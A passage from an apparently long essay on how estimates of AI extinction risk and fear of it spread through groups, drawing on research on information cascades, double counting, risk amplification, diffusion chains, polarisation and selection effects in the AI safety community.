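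A well-informed first speaker can make this worse. Suppose Farah is right 70% of the time instead of 67%. George should now follow her even if his reading disagrees, and so should everyone else. The whole group then depends on Farah and is wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call people like Farah "fashion leaders". They mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some US Navy courts still do something similar. A reading group could ask its most respected member to speak last, although a cascade might start before then.

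The model fits some cases outside AI. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites evidence that patients turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. But real cascades may break more easily than those in the model. In the long laboratory sequences in *Self-correcting information cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, cascades repeatedly formed and collapsed. When the group switched answers, it usually switched to the right one. People sometimes follow their own evidence when, according to the model, they should copy others, and this gives those who come after them new information.

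In the original model, the consensus is also fragile. Everyone in Hana's group can work out that it rests on two people's reading, so one new piece of public evidence could overturn it. Someone who has heard forty people say "dangerous" and feels certain they are right is not in this kind of cascade.

The AI field as a whole doesn't look like a single cascade either. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave answers from 0% to more than 70%, which is far more disagreement than we would expect from one. If cascades do affect doom estimates, they are more likely to do so within a reading group, an office or a circle of friends.

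### Why percentages are different

Hana's answer was useless to Ivan because she had only two options. If the members had stated probabilities instead, Farah would have said 67% and George 80%. Hana would then have said 67% if her reading pointed to safety and 89% if it pointed to danger. Ivan and everyone after him could have inferred her evidence from her number, and a large group would almost certainly find the right answer.

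Stating p(doom) as a percentage protects against cascades less than it seems to, because people also learn about each other's views from coarser signals, such as who signs an open letter or quits a job at an AI company, and many of them round their numbers. Suppose each person's evidence is right only 51% of the time, and everyone rounds to the nearest 10%. The first person believes either 51% or 49% and says "50%", so the next person learns nothing from it. Ten thousand people could all say "50%" in turn, even though a simple majority of their private signals would have been right about 98% of the time.

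An extra option can even do harm by hiding people's evidence. In an example from the 2021 review, each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, and they pick the option closest to what they believe. If the options are 0% and 100%, the first person's choice reveals their evidence. If 50% is also an option, they choose it whichever way their evidence points, because it is the nearest option to both 30% and 70%. Everyone after them does the same. With five options, the typical error of the final consensus drops from 50 percentage points to less than 20.

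### Counting one person many times

Stated probabilities only help if listeners know what went into them. Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied people who treat every earlier statement as the speaker's own evidence, forgetting that the speakers also listened to each other. In the reading group, Hana would treat Farah's 67% and George's 80% as two separate findings. But George's 80% already includes Farah's evidence, so Hana counts that evidence twice. Ivan counts it four times, once through Farah, once through George and twice through Hana. The nth speaker counts the first speaker's evidence 2^(n−2) times, so the tenth counts it 256 times, giving it as much weight as everyone else's evidence combined.

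This mistake makes people overconfident as well as wrong. Eyster and Rabin simulated groups in which signals could be of any strength and people could state any probability. In about 11% of the simulations where the right answer was yes, the tenth person put the probability of yes at 5% or less. Among perfect reasoners, this happened 0.2% of the time. Perfect reasoners who start at 50% can't be 99% sure of something false more than about 1% of the time, however they learn from each other. Double counting can therefore explain why a group is often certain and wrong, but ordinary cascades can't.

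Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) give the example of a shopper who thinks that every buyer of a popular new product independently found it to be good. A small group of friends can make the same mistake repeatedly. In another version of Eyster and Rabin's model, three people take turns speaking forever, and they get new evidence before each turn. Each would eventually learn the truth alone, but together they can become certain of something false because they keep hearing their own early opinions from each other.

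Eyster and Rabin call their model an extreme simplification, and few people would count Farah 256 times. People who hear several doom estimates may be more likely to take something like an average. Averaging won't make a group certain, but it can still hide where the number came from.

Suppose an admired researcher says 80%, while nine newcomers each have an independent impression of 20%. The newcomers speak one at a time, and each gives the average of their own impression, the researcher's 80% and whatever the earlier newcomers said. The first says (20 + 80) / 2 = 50%. The second says (20 + 80 + 50) / 3 = 50%, and all the others say 50% too. The table compares these answers with what they would have said if the earlier newcomers had reported their independent impressions instead of averages.

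| Newcomer | Averages what earlier newcomers said | Averages earlier newcomers' impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% |
| 2nd | 50% | 40% |
| 3rd | 50% | 35% |
| 5th | 50% | 30% |
| 9th | 50% | 26% |

A visitor to this group would hear nine people agree on 50% and might be impressed, but none of them would have said 50% based on the arguments alone. The average of the ten original views is 26%. Adding more newcomers wouldn't help, because the researcher's view makes up half of each new estimate. That view enters the average once directly and again as half of every earlier newcomer's estimate.

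The 50% estimate could still be right. It would be sensible if the researcher deserved as much weight as all nine newcomers combined, and perhaps the researcher does. But everyone in the group meant to give the researcher the same weight as anyone else, and the last newcomer gave the researcher five times that much.

The same thing happens with low estimates. If the admired person says almost 0%, all nine newcomers say 10%, while the average of the ten original views is 18%.

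Copied estimates can also mislead the person they came from. Suppose the researcher finds a flaw in an argument and drops from 80% to 40%, then asks nine people, who all say 50%. Averaging their answers with the new 40% gives 49%. The researcher has moved 9 points back toward the old estimate, partly because that estimate influenced the nine answers.

### An incentive to exaggerate

Some listeners try to correct for this by discounting high estimates. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described "deferring at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and are very worried. The commenter found their arguments fairly persuasive, but lowered the resulting estimate to near 5% because of concerns about their social environment. The commenter also noted that if listeners discount high estimates, people who want to be taken seriously have a reason to state even higher ones.

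Suppose a speaker believes the risk is 20%, and a listener who starts at 4% gives the speaker's estimate a weight of one quarter. If the speaker is honest, the listener moves to 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4, or 8%. To bring the listener to 20%, the speaker would have to say 68%. If listeners notice the exaggeration and reduce the weight to 0.15, even a claim of 100% would move them only to about 18%. They would also discount honest speakers, since they can't tell them from the ones who exaggerate.

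Optimists have less room to exaggerate, at least with listeners who average percentages. Someone who believes the risk is 1% can't go lower than zero. If a listener starts at 20% and gives the optimist's estimate a weight of one quarter, hearing 0% instead of 1% lowers the result by only a quarter of a percentage point. A listener who thinks in orders of magnitude might respond more to "one in a billion".

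Another forum user replied that this incentive could exist, but that they didn't see it happening. Neither offered data. Comparing people's public estimates with their anonymous ones could help detect exaggeration, since pessimists who exaggerate should give higher numbers in public. But someone afraid of looking like a crank might give lower ones, so finding no difference wouldn't prove that everyone is honest.

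### Saying whose number it is

As a remedy, Clarke proposes that people say whom they are deferring to, and how, whenever they report a view that isn't their own, and that they ask others how they arrived at theirs. In Clarke's examples about timelines, one person says they put their own numbers into a published forecasting model after half an hour's thought, another says they simply defer to Ajeya Cotra, and a third says, "I honestly don't know who to defer to".

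This would prevent the repeated counting in the example of the nine newcomers. If the first one says "50%, halfway between my own 20% and the researcher's 80%", the next newcomer can use the 20% and count the researcher's estimate only once. Saying "50%, with half the weight on the researcher's view" would also be enough, because a listener who knows about the 80% can work out that the newcomer's own estimate is 2 × 50 − 80, or 20%.

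Benson-Tilsen makes a similar proposal in *The problem of graceful deference*. He chose his research topic mainly because of Yudkowsky, and now regrets not admitting it. He thinks people can't avoid deferring on most questions but can say when they do. If someone says "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X", a critic can respond to Yudkowsky's reasons instead of to what Benson-Tilsen calls "an amorphous unaccountable ooze". The critic can also check whether Yudkowsky really thinks X, which would be useful with doom estimates because people often repeat them without their conditions.

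Being open about whom you defer to doesn't make that person more reliable, though. If a hundred people say they are following Yudkowsky and he is wrong, everyone knows they share a single opinion, but a hundred people are still acting on it. Wei Dai argued in the comments that many of those who deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy could have used his writings as background and formed their own judgement. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of the questions involved could take a career to master.

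Another reader worried that the proposal would discourage people from defending their views. The reader thought it is healthy, when somebody challenges a belief you act on, to give the best arguments for it and see whether they hold up. A newcomer can do this and still admit to deferring, by saying, "I mostly believe this because Bengio does, but the best argument I know is this one." Benson-Tilsen agreed, and thought it would get easier with practice and with less pressure on people to pretend they have thought everything through for themselves.

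That pressure is probably the main drawback. The user who told the story about Hassabis had spent the year before Clarke's post asking people whom they deferred to on timelines. Most didn't answer, and some just said they had heard it from a lot of people. A newcomer who says "20%, but that's Bengio's figure" can look less thoughtful than one who just says "20%", so anyone who discloses alone may lose status. Everyone would be better informed if they all disclosed their sources, but each person has a reason to wait for others to go first.

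Some people disclose their deference anyway. In reply to Clarke, one commenter named a forecaster who had moved them towards later dates and two people who had moved them towards earlier ones. The commenter added that the case for dangerous AI had made sense to them when they read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015, but that they had mostly deferred to him because he was so much smarter than they were. Another forum user, who had also spent time among graduate students and law students, suspected that effective altruists defer no more than those groups but admit it much more often. If so, people can at least follow a norm of disclosing deference.

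It also takes effort, and sometimes more self-knowledge than people have. Someone who accepted an argument because of who made it, or who has forgotten where their number came from, may sincerely report an independent view. Others got their number from a friend who had borrowed it too. One commenter hoped that Clarke's survey would catch some "deference cycles", such as two people who each hold a view because the other does. Each could truthfully name the other as their source, and a listener would have to question both to learn that neither had started with evidence.

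Forecasters whose numbers many people use can help by publishing the view they hold before deferring to others. One forecaster of AI timelines explained on the forum that they usually state probabilities closer to their own view "to avoid deference cascades". Taking other people's opinions into account would make their forecast a bit wider and move its midpoint later. They admitted that the two views are hard to separate, because their own comes from talking to many different people. The published number is also only "somewhat closer" to the independent one, so a reader can't tell exactly how much of it comes from others unless the forecaster states both.

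A different forum user suggested that how much to defer depends on a person's role. Somebody with money to give away should defer whenever others know better, because their job is to make good decisions. But other people should be careful about copying their view, since it may contain very little independent evidence. Somebody whose job is to produce forecasts should often report an independent impression, because others will build on it. Most newcomers have both roles at different times. They can give the experts as much weight as they like when choosing a career, but when a reading group shares estimates, the others will learn more if a newcomer gives the estimate they had before hearing anyone else's.

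## How fear grows in close-knit groups

A group's fear and its probability estimates can spread separately. Suppose Julia has thought for a year that p(doom) is about 10%. She spends a weekend at a retreat with people who are visibly afraid, and afterwards she can't sleep, but she would still say 10%. Karim goes to the same retreat, hears that most people there say 40%, and adopts the figure as calmly as he would accept an economist's inflation forecast.

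Fear and estimates often rise together. A high estimate is frightening if you take it seriously, and fear can push the estimate higher. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) cites research suggesting that people who dread an outcome tend to overestimate its probability. So in a month, Julia may be saying 20% without having heard a new argument.

But fear can also change without a change in how likely someone thinks the danger is. Rodriguez (2026) interviewed Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Greenberg asked her to imagine a dial that controlled her fear. She said she would turn it "way down", though not to zero, and she had learned nothing new about the danger. Some people who answered a survey by Greenberg's team said they became less anxious once they started concrete work on the problem.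 One person's new job hardly changes the risk of extinction, so they had probably found the danger easier to bear without thinking it less likely.

### How a warning gets stronger or weaker

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why dangers that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public concern. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Kasperson and his colleagues thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner, led to stricter rules and increased opposition to nuclear power.

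"The Social Amplification of Risk" borrows the idea of amplification from communications theory. News of a danger passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the message, weakens or drops others, and sends on a new version. Everyone who hears the message and talks about it is a station too.

Fear grows in two stages. First, information about a risk spreads, and it causes more alarm if there is a lot of it, experts dispute it in public, somebody dramatises it, or it calls up strong images such as mushroom clouds. Balanced coverage may not help much, because reassuring claims don't necessarily cancel out frightening ones. Then people interpret what they have heard, using mental shortcuts, their values and their group's views. They also consider what an event implies about the future. A train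 crash that kills many people may cause little lasting concern because people understand trains, while a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can suggest that worse is coming.

Kasperson and colleagues list several events likely to send a strong signal of this kind. One is an official resigning for reasons of conscience, which suggests to the public that the people in charge are hiding the risk. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits this description well, and it could have alarmed people even if they learned nothing new about AI from it.

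The framework also covers groups that dampen fear. Friends and colleagues help people check whether a worry is reasonable, but they tend to share the same biases, so they can make a warning seem more or less serious. In 1988 the public showed little interest in some serious, well-documented dangers, including smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt. Some dampening is necessary, since nobody could cope if they reacted fully to every danger they heard about. A programmer whose colleagues laugh whenever someone mentions AI doom may end up with a borrowed estimate of nearly zero.

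Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea that there is a true risk which society then distorts, so by "amplification" they don't mean exaggeration. They think public concern can correct technical assessments that leave out harms such as lost trust in institutions. This is less convincing for p(doom), because whether an AI system kills everyone doesn't depend on how people feel about it.

They called their framework "fledgling," and it is better at describing what happened than at predicting it. It allows for friends either spreading fear or calming it, so we can't use it to predict which a new AI safety group will do. In a 2026 experiment on AI health advice, reported in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, people who saw coverage that stressed the risks considered the advice riskier. This is some evidence for the media's role, though a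 chatbot's medical mistakes are a much more ordinary worry than extinction.

### What survives ten conversations

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) tested what happens to a warning as people pass it on. The topic was triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent that almost none of the participants had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles presenting different views of it, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. The study used 15 chains of about ten people each.

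Most of the information disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, and 13 reached the next conversation. Only three remained at the end, all distorted, along with two of the seven pieces that people had added along the way. The chains also diverged, with one ending on the topic of breastfeeding and another on Greenpeace protests. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another chain's, and by the tenth conversation 87% was missing.

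Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. According to the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the number of alarming statements at the tenth position was about 24% of the number at the first, compared with 11% for reassuring statements. The ratio of alarming to reassuring statements therefore roughly doubled. People who considered triclosan dangerous tended to make the message more alarming, and less worried people tended to make it less alarming, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

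The messages became more alarming down the chain, and listeners' views moved a bit less than half of the way towards the message they heard. It is less clear that listeners became more afraid. Because participants didn't know triclosan, the researchers first asked them how dangerous they considered chemicals in food and cosmetics, then compared this with their later rating of triclosan. According to the fitted line, someone whose message was exactly as alarming as their earlier view rated triclosan 14 points lower out of 100, but participants may just have thought triclosan less dangerous than chemicals in general.

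Jagiello and Hills ran a similar experiment with 154 people, who wrote messages online instead of talking. Seven chains discussed nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and seven discussed food additives, which worried the participants less. The first person in each chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. At each step in the nuclear chains, a statement had a 37% chance of being left out and a 43% chance of being distorted. The figures for food additives were similar.

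In the nuclear messages, 74% of statements were negative, compared with 65% in the food additive messages. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. After taking part, people rated their topic about 13 points more dangerous on a 100-point scale, with no clear difference between topics. People who already knew more about their topic changed their minds less.

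The chains split in two after the fifth person. On one branch, the sixth person read the original balanced articles as well as the fifth person's message. Only 20% of the statements in their own message were distorted, compared with 61% on the other branch. But in the nuclear chains, these messages were still much more negative than those at the start, and not significantly less negative than those on the other branch. Jagiello and Hills conclude that balanced information did little to undo the bias. With only seven nuclear chains, though, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

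AI extinction has all the features that make people dread a risk, since it would be fatal, catastrophic, involuntary and hard to control. If talk about it changes in the retelling as talk about nuclear energy did, a newcomer who hears about it fifth-hand will hear mostly the frightening parts. A number such as 50% may also be passed on more reliably than the reasoning and conditions attached to it, because it is easy to remember. But nobody seems to have tested p(doom) in such a chain, and both experiments used people who were mostly strangers. Friends might frighten each other more, but they can also ask the next day what somebody meant.

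The experiments can't show whether fear and estimates spread separately. Jagiello and Hills asked people how concerned they would be about a new nuclear plant near their home and how dangerous they considered nuclear energy, but repeated only the danger question after the messages. So nobody knows whether concern changed more or less than the danger ratings. In an experiment on AI, researchers could ask for both a p(doom) and a fear rating before and after the messages.

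### When discussion makes a group more extreme

In psychology, group polarisation is the tendency of a group's average view to move further in the direction it already leaned after discussion. A reading group that starts out fairly worried about AI may end the evening very worried, while a group of sceptics may become more dismissive. Unlike a cascade, polarisation can happen even when everyone uses their own evidence and argues sincerely.

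There are two standard explanations for why fear grows in close-knit groups. Members of a worried group know more reasons for worry than for calm, so most of the arguments that are new to each person favor worry. People also compare themselves with the others, and when the group approves of worry, they may become a little more worried to avoid seeming half-hearted.

A group is sometimes right to become more extreme. Suppose five people start from even odds, and each finds independent evidence that makes danger twice as likely as safety. Alone, each should put the chance of danger at 67%. If they share what they found, the odds double five times to 32 to 1, and all five should say 97%. But if they all read the same book, they have only one piece of evidence and should still say 67%.

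A group can also become more extreme just by repeating a message. In a simulation by Moussaïd and colleagues, each person moves part of the way towards the message they hear, then passes it on with a small change that tends to fit their own view. Suppose everyone in a chain starts with a worry level of 0.8 out of 1 and moves halfway towards the message. The first person hears ten alarming and ten reassuring statements. The table shows the average result if each speaker can add or drop one statement of each kind.

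| Position in the chain | Alarming share of the message heard | Worry level after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 0.65 |
| 10th | 67% | 0.73 |
| 15th | 79% | 0.80 |
| 21st | nearly 100% | 0.90 |

The balanced message calms the first few people. By the 15th person it has no effect, because the people before them have turned it into what everyone already thought, and by the 21st it makes people more worried than they were. In a chain of people who start at 0.2, the reverse happens and they end up at 0.1. In the simulations, even a message that contradicted the group's view could end up strengthening it. When the members started with varied views, as in the real experiment, their final views varied a lot too.

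AI safety discussions don't always go this way. The AI specialists' median estimate fell during the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, but they spent part of it arguing with superforecasters, who were less worried. A reading group of ten students who were all worried might behave more like the simulation.

### Camps, workshops and the Bay Area

The forecaster Nuño Sempere suspects that some people became worried about AI partly because of where they heard about it. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere observes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to think the risk is higher. Sempere thinks this happens because leaders there treat arguments for a high risk as the rational ones, which gives newcomers a strong incentive to be persuaded by such arguments and to think of more of them.

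Sempere's main concern is that isolating people from their normal lives for days or weeks makes them more receptive to strange ideas, "whether they are right or wrong". Sempere had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people, and was "a bit freaked out" by how far it did this. Until 2019 the camp belonged to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI that taught reasoning skills at residential workshops.

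Sempere also quotes a Facebook comment by a CFAR cofounder who had left the organisation. The cofounder wrote that the workshops were meant to "wow people", and that they also had a usually hidden aim, which was to make people scared about AI risk in a particular way and possibly recruit them to projects like MIRI's. The cofounder thought CFAR became more honest in 2016, when it said openly that its work was about existential risk.

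The evidence for these serious claims is limited. Sempere describes the essay as largely a reaction to a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody holds now. Sempere also calls the change of mind about these groups personal and doesn't necessarily expect it to apply elsewhere. An ESPR instructor told Sempere that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to reduce these problems. CFAR stopped running its main workshops for about five years, then announced two new pilots. It now wants to be called "A Center for Applied Rationality" so that it doesn't look like the one official centre.

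Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied to Sempere on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that there was some unhealthy social pressure, but thought that wider society exerts stronger pressure in the opposite direction. The idea of AI killing everyone sounded weird and like science fiction to him too, and he found it hard to take seriously emotionally. Thinking about it for a long time, working through concrete scenarios and discussing it with other people helped him judge the arguments on their merits.

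Bensinger had heard conflicting stories about CFAR and didn't trust every former employee to report accurately, though he thought the cofounder's account described a realistic way for such things to go wrong. He had attended two of its workshops, in 2013 and 2018, and neither had seemed dishonest to him. He also said his account of the benefits of company was "just autobiography", and that if Sempere had felt pressured, Sempere was probably right about that.

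Both of them could be right. Someone who leaves a sceptical office for a worried group house exchanges one kind of pressure for another, and a higher estimate afterwards doesn't show which pressure was distorting their judgement. Company helps people think about a strange idea whether or not the idea is true, so it matters whether anyone in the group disagrees. People who move to the Bay Area may also have been heading towards higher estimates already. A residential programme with more good applicants than places could learn more by filling the last places by lottery, then comparing the estimates and fear of those who got in with those of the applicants who didn't.

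Some small groups in the rationalist community have gone well beyond a high p(doom) and adopted very strange beliefs. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an insider's account from 2025, Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" of them. Brennan blames habits such as acting on unusual ideas and talking about psychology in closed circles, and recommends keeping friends outside the group. The community is much larger than these groups, so they don't tell us much about an ordinary reading group.

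### Distress among people who work on the problem

In 2026 Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. The median respondent picked six psychological challenges from a list. The most common were trouble switching off from work (68%), feeling like an impostor (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Forty-five percent had considered cutting back or leaving, but Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that very few seemed to have a clinical disorder.

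People who were struggling may have been more likely to respond, and the results mix AI safety with other causes. Most of the common problems also occur in other demanding jobs. Fear of death, which is closer to what a high p(doom) might cause, affected 22% of respondents. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that in an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Another replied that academics have worse pay and less secure jobs, so similar results in AI safety might mean that the subject itself is a burden. The first commenter answered that many AI safety jobs are temporary too.

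Other evidence is mixed. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a resident at Constellation, an office shared by people from many AI safety organisations, reports seeing "a fair amount of burnout" there. But *Positive effects of EA on mental health* cites a large 2022 survey in which most respondents said effective altruism was neutral or good for their mental health. Rodriguez recalls feeling a "high" when she first became convinced existential risks were real, because she had learned something important and could help. Greenberg thinks this is common, since people like having special knowledge, a purpose and a community. These rewards could make a frightening estimate attractive.

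None of these surveys compares people's distress with their p(doom) or records where they got their estimate. Greenberg's respondents were mostly between 25 and 45, so that survey also provides little evidence about students, who may be the most likely to borrow an estimate.

A borrowed estimate could be harder to live with than one's own. If a student takes a 60% estimate from an admired researcher, the student can't tell whether this week's news should raise or lower it, and may keep checking what the researcher thinks. Greenberg warns that listing the evidence for and against a worry, a common therapy exercise, rarely helps people who have already studied existential risk and concluded that it is high. The exercise might help someone who has borrowed the conclusion, because they haven't yet looked at the evidence, though they could find that it supports the researcher.

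### The costs of too much fear and too much calm

Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists three harms from excessive estimates. People may neglect other dangers, including other risks from AI. They may become anxious and alienated. And the community may look irrational, cultish or even threatening to outsiders, which makes it harder to recruit and keep people. Garfinkel adds that alarm may still be justified, but wants people who are alarmed to have good enough reasons.

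Only the first of these harms depends on the estimate being wrong. If the risk really is 80%, it makes sense to put AI ahead of other dangers, but people will still be anxious and outsiders may still find them strange. Fear can also lead to badly chosen precautions. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues note that shutdown and startup are among the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

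False calm can do at least as much damage, because people who wrongly believe they are safe don't prepare. Someone who borrows LeCun's near-zero estimate from confident colleagues may never look at the arguments, and will feel no distress that might prompt them to.

Calm can also spread faster than fear. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* reports a game in which players could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals before a possible disaster. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when they were false. The chain experiments, which seem to contradict this result, used a different task. People in the chains chose what to repeat from a set of articles, while players in the game had to judge whether a disaster was about to happen.

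In a follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals again spread further than true warnings in the first round with a disaster. In later rounds the warnings spread further, apparently because the players had learned from experience. People can't learn about extinction from repeated experience, so an AI safety group, or a group of sceptics, would have to learn from smaller failures and from forecasts about the next few years.

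## Who joins, and which arguments get made

A group's average doom estimate can rise even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 40 students come to the first meeting of an AI safety reading group. Twenty of them put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, twelve at 20% and eight at 50%, so the average is 18.5%. By the end of term, 18 students from the lowest group and six from the middle group have stopped coming, while the eight most worried have all stayed. The average among the remaining 16 is about 33%, and a visitor might think the group had made its members more pessimistic.

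This is a selection effect, the main alternative to the idea that people pick up high estimates from each other. It can also produce low estimates. When worried employees resign from an AI company, the average level of worry among its staff falls, although no one who stayed has become less worried.

Organisations also choose their members. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. An independent researcher hiring for a new team told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to take on someone he already knows. This doesn't show that anyone selects people for a high p(doom). But if worried people apply, become more worried through their colleagues and later choose the next recruits, selection and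 social influence will reinforce each other.

### Why friends agree

Two friends may both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 40% because one influenced the other, because they became friends through a shared taste for strange arguments, or because they read the same news. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives a similar example, in which Ian's parents ask whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. The paper lists several reasons why he might say yes. Joey's example may inspire him. The two may have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and people who love roller coasters may also like jumping off bridges. Or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them.

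The right explanation matters because stopping Joey from jumping off the bridge will also stop Ian if Ian copies him, but not if they just have the same tastes.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't generally separate influence from selection when people choose their friends partly on a trait that nobody has measured. Following people over time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Leila and Marco became friends because they both take speculative ideas seriously. In January they both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Leila reads about a worrying experiment in March and goes up to 30%, and Marco does the same in May. He would have raised his estimate without her, but he seems to have got it from her. To tell the difference, researchers would have to run an experiment, make strong assumptions, or measure the traits that lead people either to become friends or to raise their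 estimates.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In simulations by Shalizi and Thomas, imitation alone made a trait appear to affect people's choices when it didn't. If philosophy students mostly befriend each other and a popular one puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, they may end up more worried than the chemists, even though studying philosophy doesn't make anyone worry about AI.

In other settings, much of what looked like influence has turned out to be selection. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* cites research that attributed at least half of the adoptions of a social media app to similarity between friends. The researchers compared users on 46 characteristics, but Shalizi and Thomas point out that unmeasured characteristics could still explain some of the remaining "influence". Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020), in *Multidimensional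 diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, found that ignoring people's earlier choices leads to a serious overestimate of peer influence. Installing an app is very different from forming a view about extinction, so the "half" doesn't carry over to p(doom). But anyone who assumes that a group of worried friends caught the worry from each other is probably overestimating contagion.

### Sempere's argument about arguments

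Nuño Sempere's 2023 essay applies the same idea to arguments. Sempere felt uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, and thought people reached them partly because a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, while no community has put as much work into the arguments against.

Sceptics also tend to leave early. Sempere, who belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety, quotes a discussion among its members. One of them said that people whose first reaction to AI risk is that the chance can't be more than one in a million will probably go and do something else rather than spend years arguing with those who worry about it. The forecaster gave the examples of neuroscientists who think the relevant abilities are out of reach for current methods, and engineers who find progress in AI more plodding than extraordinary.

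People who leave unconvinced by the case for doom would probably give weak reasons if asked, and the worried side would have good replies. With years of work, those who left might have built a much stronger case. A newcomer therefore compares a well-developed case for doom with an undeveloped case against it, so the case for doom may look better even if the newcomer judges every argument fairly.

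Sempere compared this to Christian apologetics, the defence of Christianity by argument. Full-time apologists far outnumber their full-time opponents, so a newcomer will find that the apologists have an answer to every objection. Like Marxists and libertarians, apologists can sincerely feel that their critics haven't read the replies. Sempere recalls taking a while to understand Aquinas's five proofs of God and then to see why they fail.

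This argument weakens only one reason for a high estimate, which is that the case for doom seems to win whenever people debate it. It doesn't show that the worried side is wrong. As the forecaster also noted, defenders of evolution built up a similar stock of replies to creationists, and the defenders were right. The forecaster thought it would be more informative to know which side people tend to join as they learn more.

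The economist Philip Trammell described a related process in a blog post that Sempere recommends. Suppose the case for doom has five steps, and each one convinces a random 80% of the people who hear it. Anyone who rejects a step leaves.

| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 |

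The 328 people who accept all five steps can truthfully say that 80% of those who heard the whole case believe it. They can also tell a sceptic of any step that four out of five people who considered that step accepted it. But 67% of the original thousand rejected the case, and about as many would have rejected some part of it if everyone had heard it to the end. These numbers would be the same whether the case was right or wrong. If the first step were so odd that only 20% of people stayed, even fewer critics would be left to look for mistakes in the later steps.

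Sempere had heard some very worried people say that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting their view, so they can convince people only one at a time. We would expect this from the table. A newcomer who objects to step 2 and hears a good reply may give in without ever hearing the objections of those who left at steps 1, 3, 4 and 5.

### Bensinger's replies

Rob Bensinger thought the selection argument had little force. He considered effective altruists and rationalists more reasonable than apologists, particularly because they are much more likely to look for flaws in their own arguments. He also thought the field was old enough that people had put a lot of effort into both sides. He argued that even if ten times as much work went into finding reasons to worry, the imbalance would matter much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Newcomers can read the existing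 arguments and needn't assume that the whole planet has missed something huge.

The point about diminishing returns is sound only if the sceptics have also found most of their best arguments. Bensinger himself suspected that their effort had been shallower, saying that people find different arguments when trying to win a water-cooler conversation than when working on a question full-time. If so, the worried side may have been on its thousandth argument while the sceptics were near their tenth. The imbalance is probably smaller now than in 2023, because far more people have joined the debate, including some with a financial interest in showing that AI is safe.

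One critic replied that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research, while nobody drew a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". Bensinger answered that he had published a long list of reasons to be less worried. He also warned that readers can leave someone who expects doom no way to persuade them. If that person gives more arguments for doom than for hope, readers may suspect them of hiding the hopeful ones, and if they give equal numbers, readers may decide they can't really believe that doom is likely.

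Sempere responded that a field's arguments can be one-sided without anyone hiding anything. Medieval authors wrote many proofs of God without conspiring, and each could have been honest. Sempere would still change an estimate in response to experiments, mathematical proofs or very compelling arguments, but gives much less weight to fuzzy arguments from a one-sided field. This avoids Bensinger's trap, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who looked for it.

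Experiments are a harder case, since people choose which ones to run and how to describe them. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who worry that most papers on "scheming" by AI systems come from a few overlapping authors, who are already concerned and may read too much into what they see. Companies can filter evidence the other way. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier at the company to make claims about how good AI will be than to discuss its downsides. A newcomer may therefore get a selection of alarming results from one source and reassuring ones from another.

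### Do experts worry because they know more?

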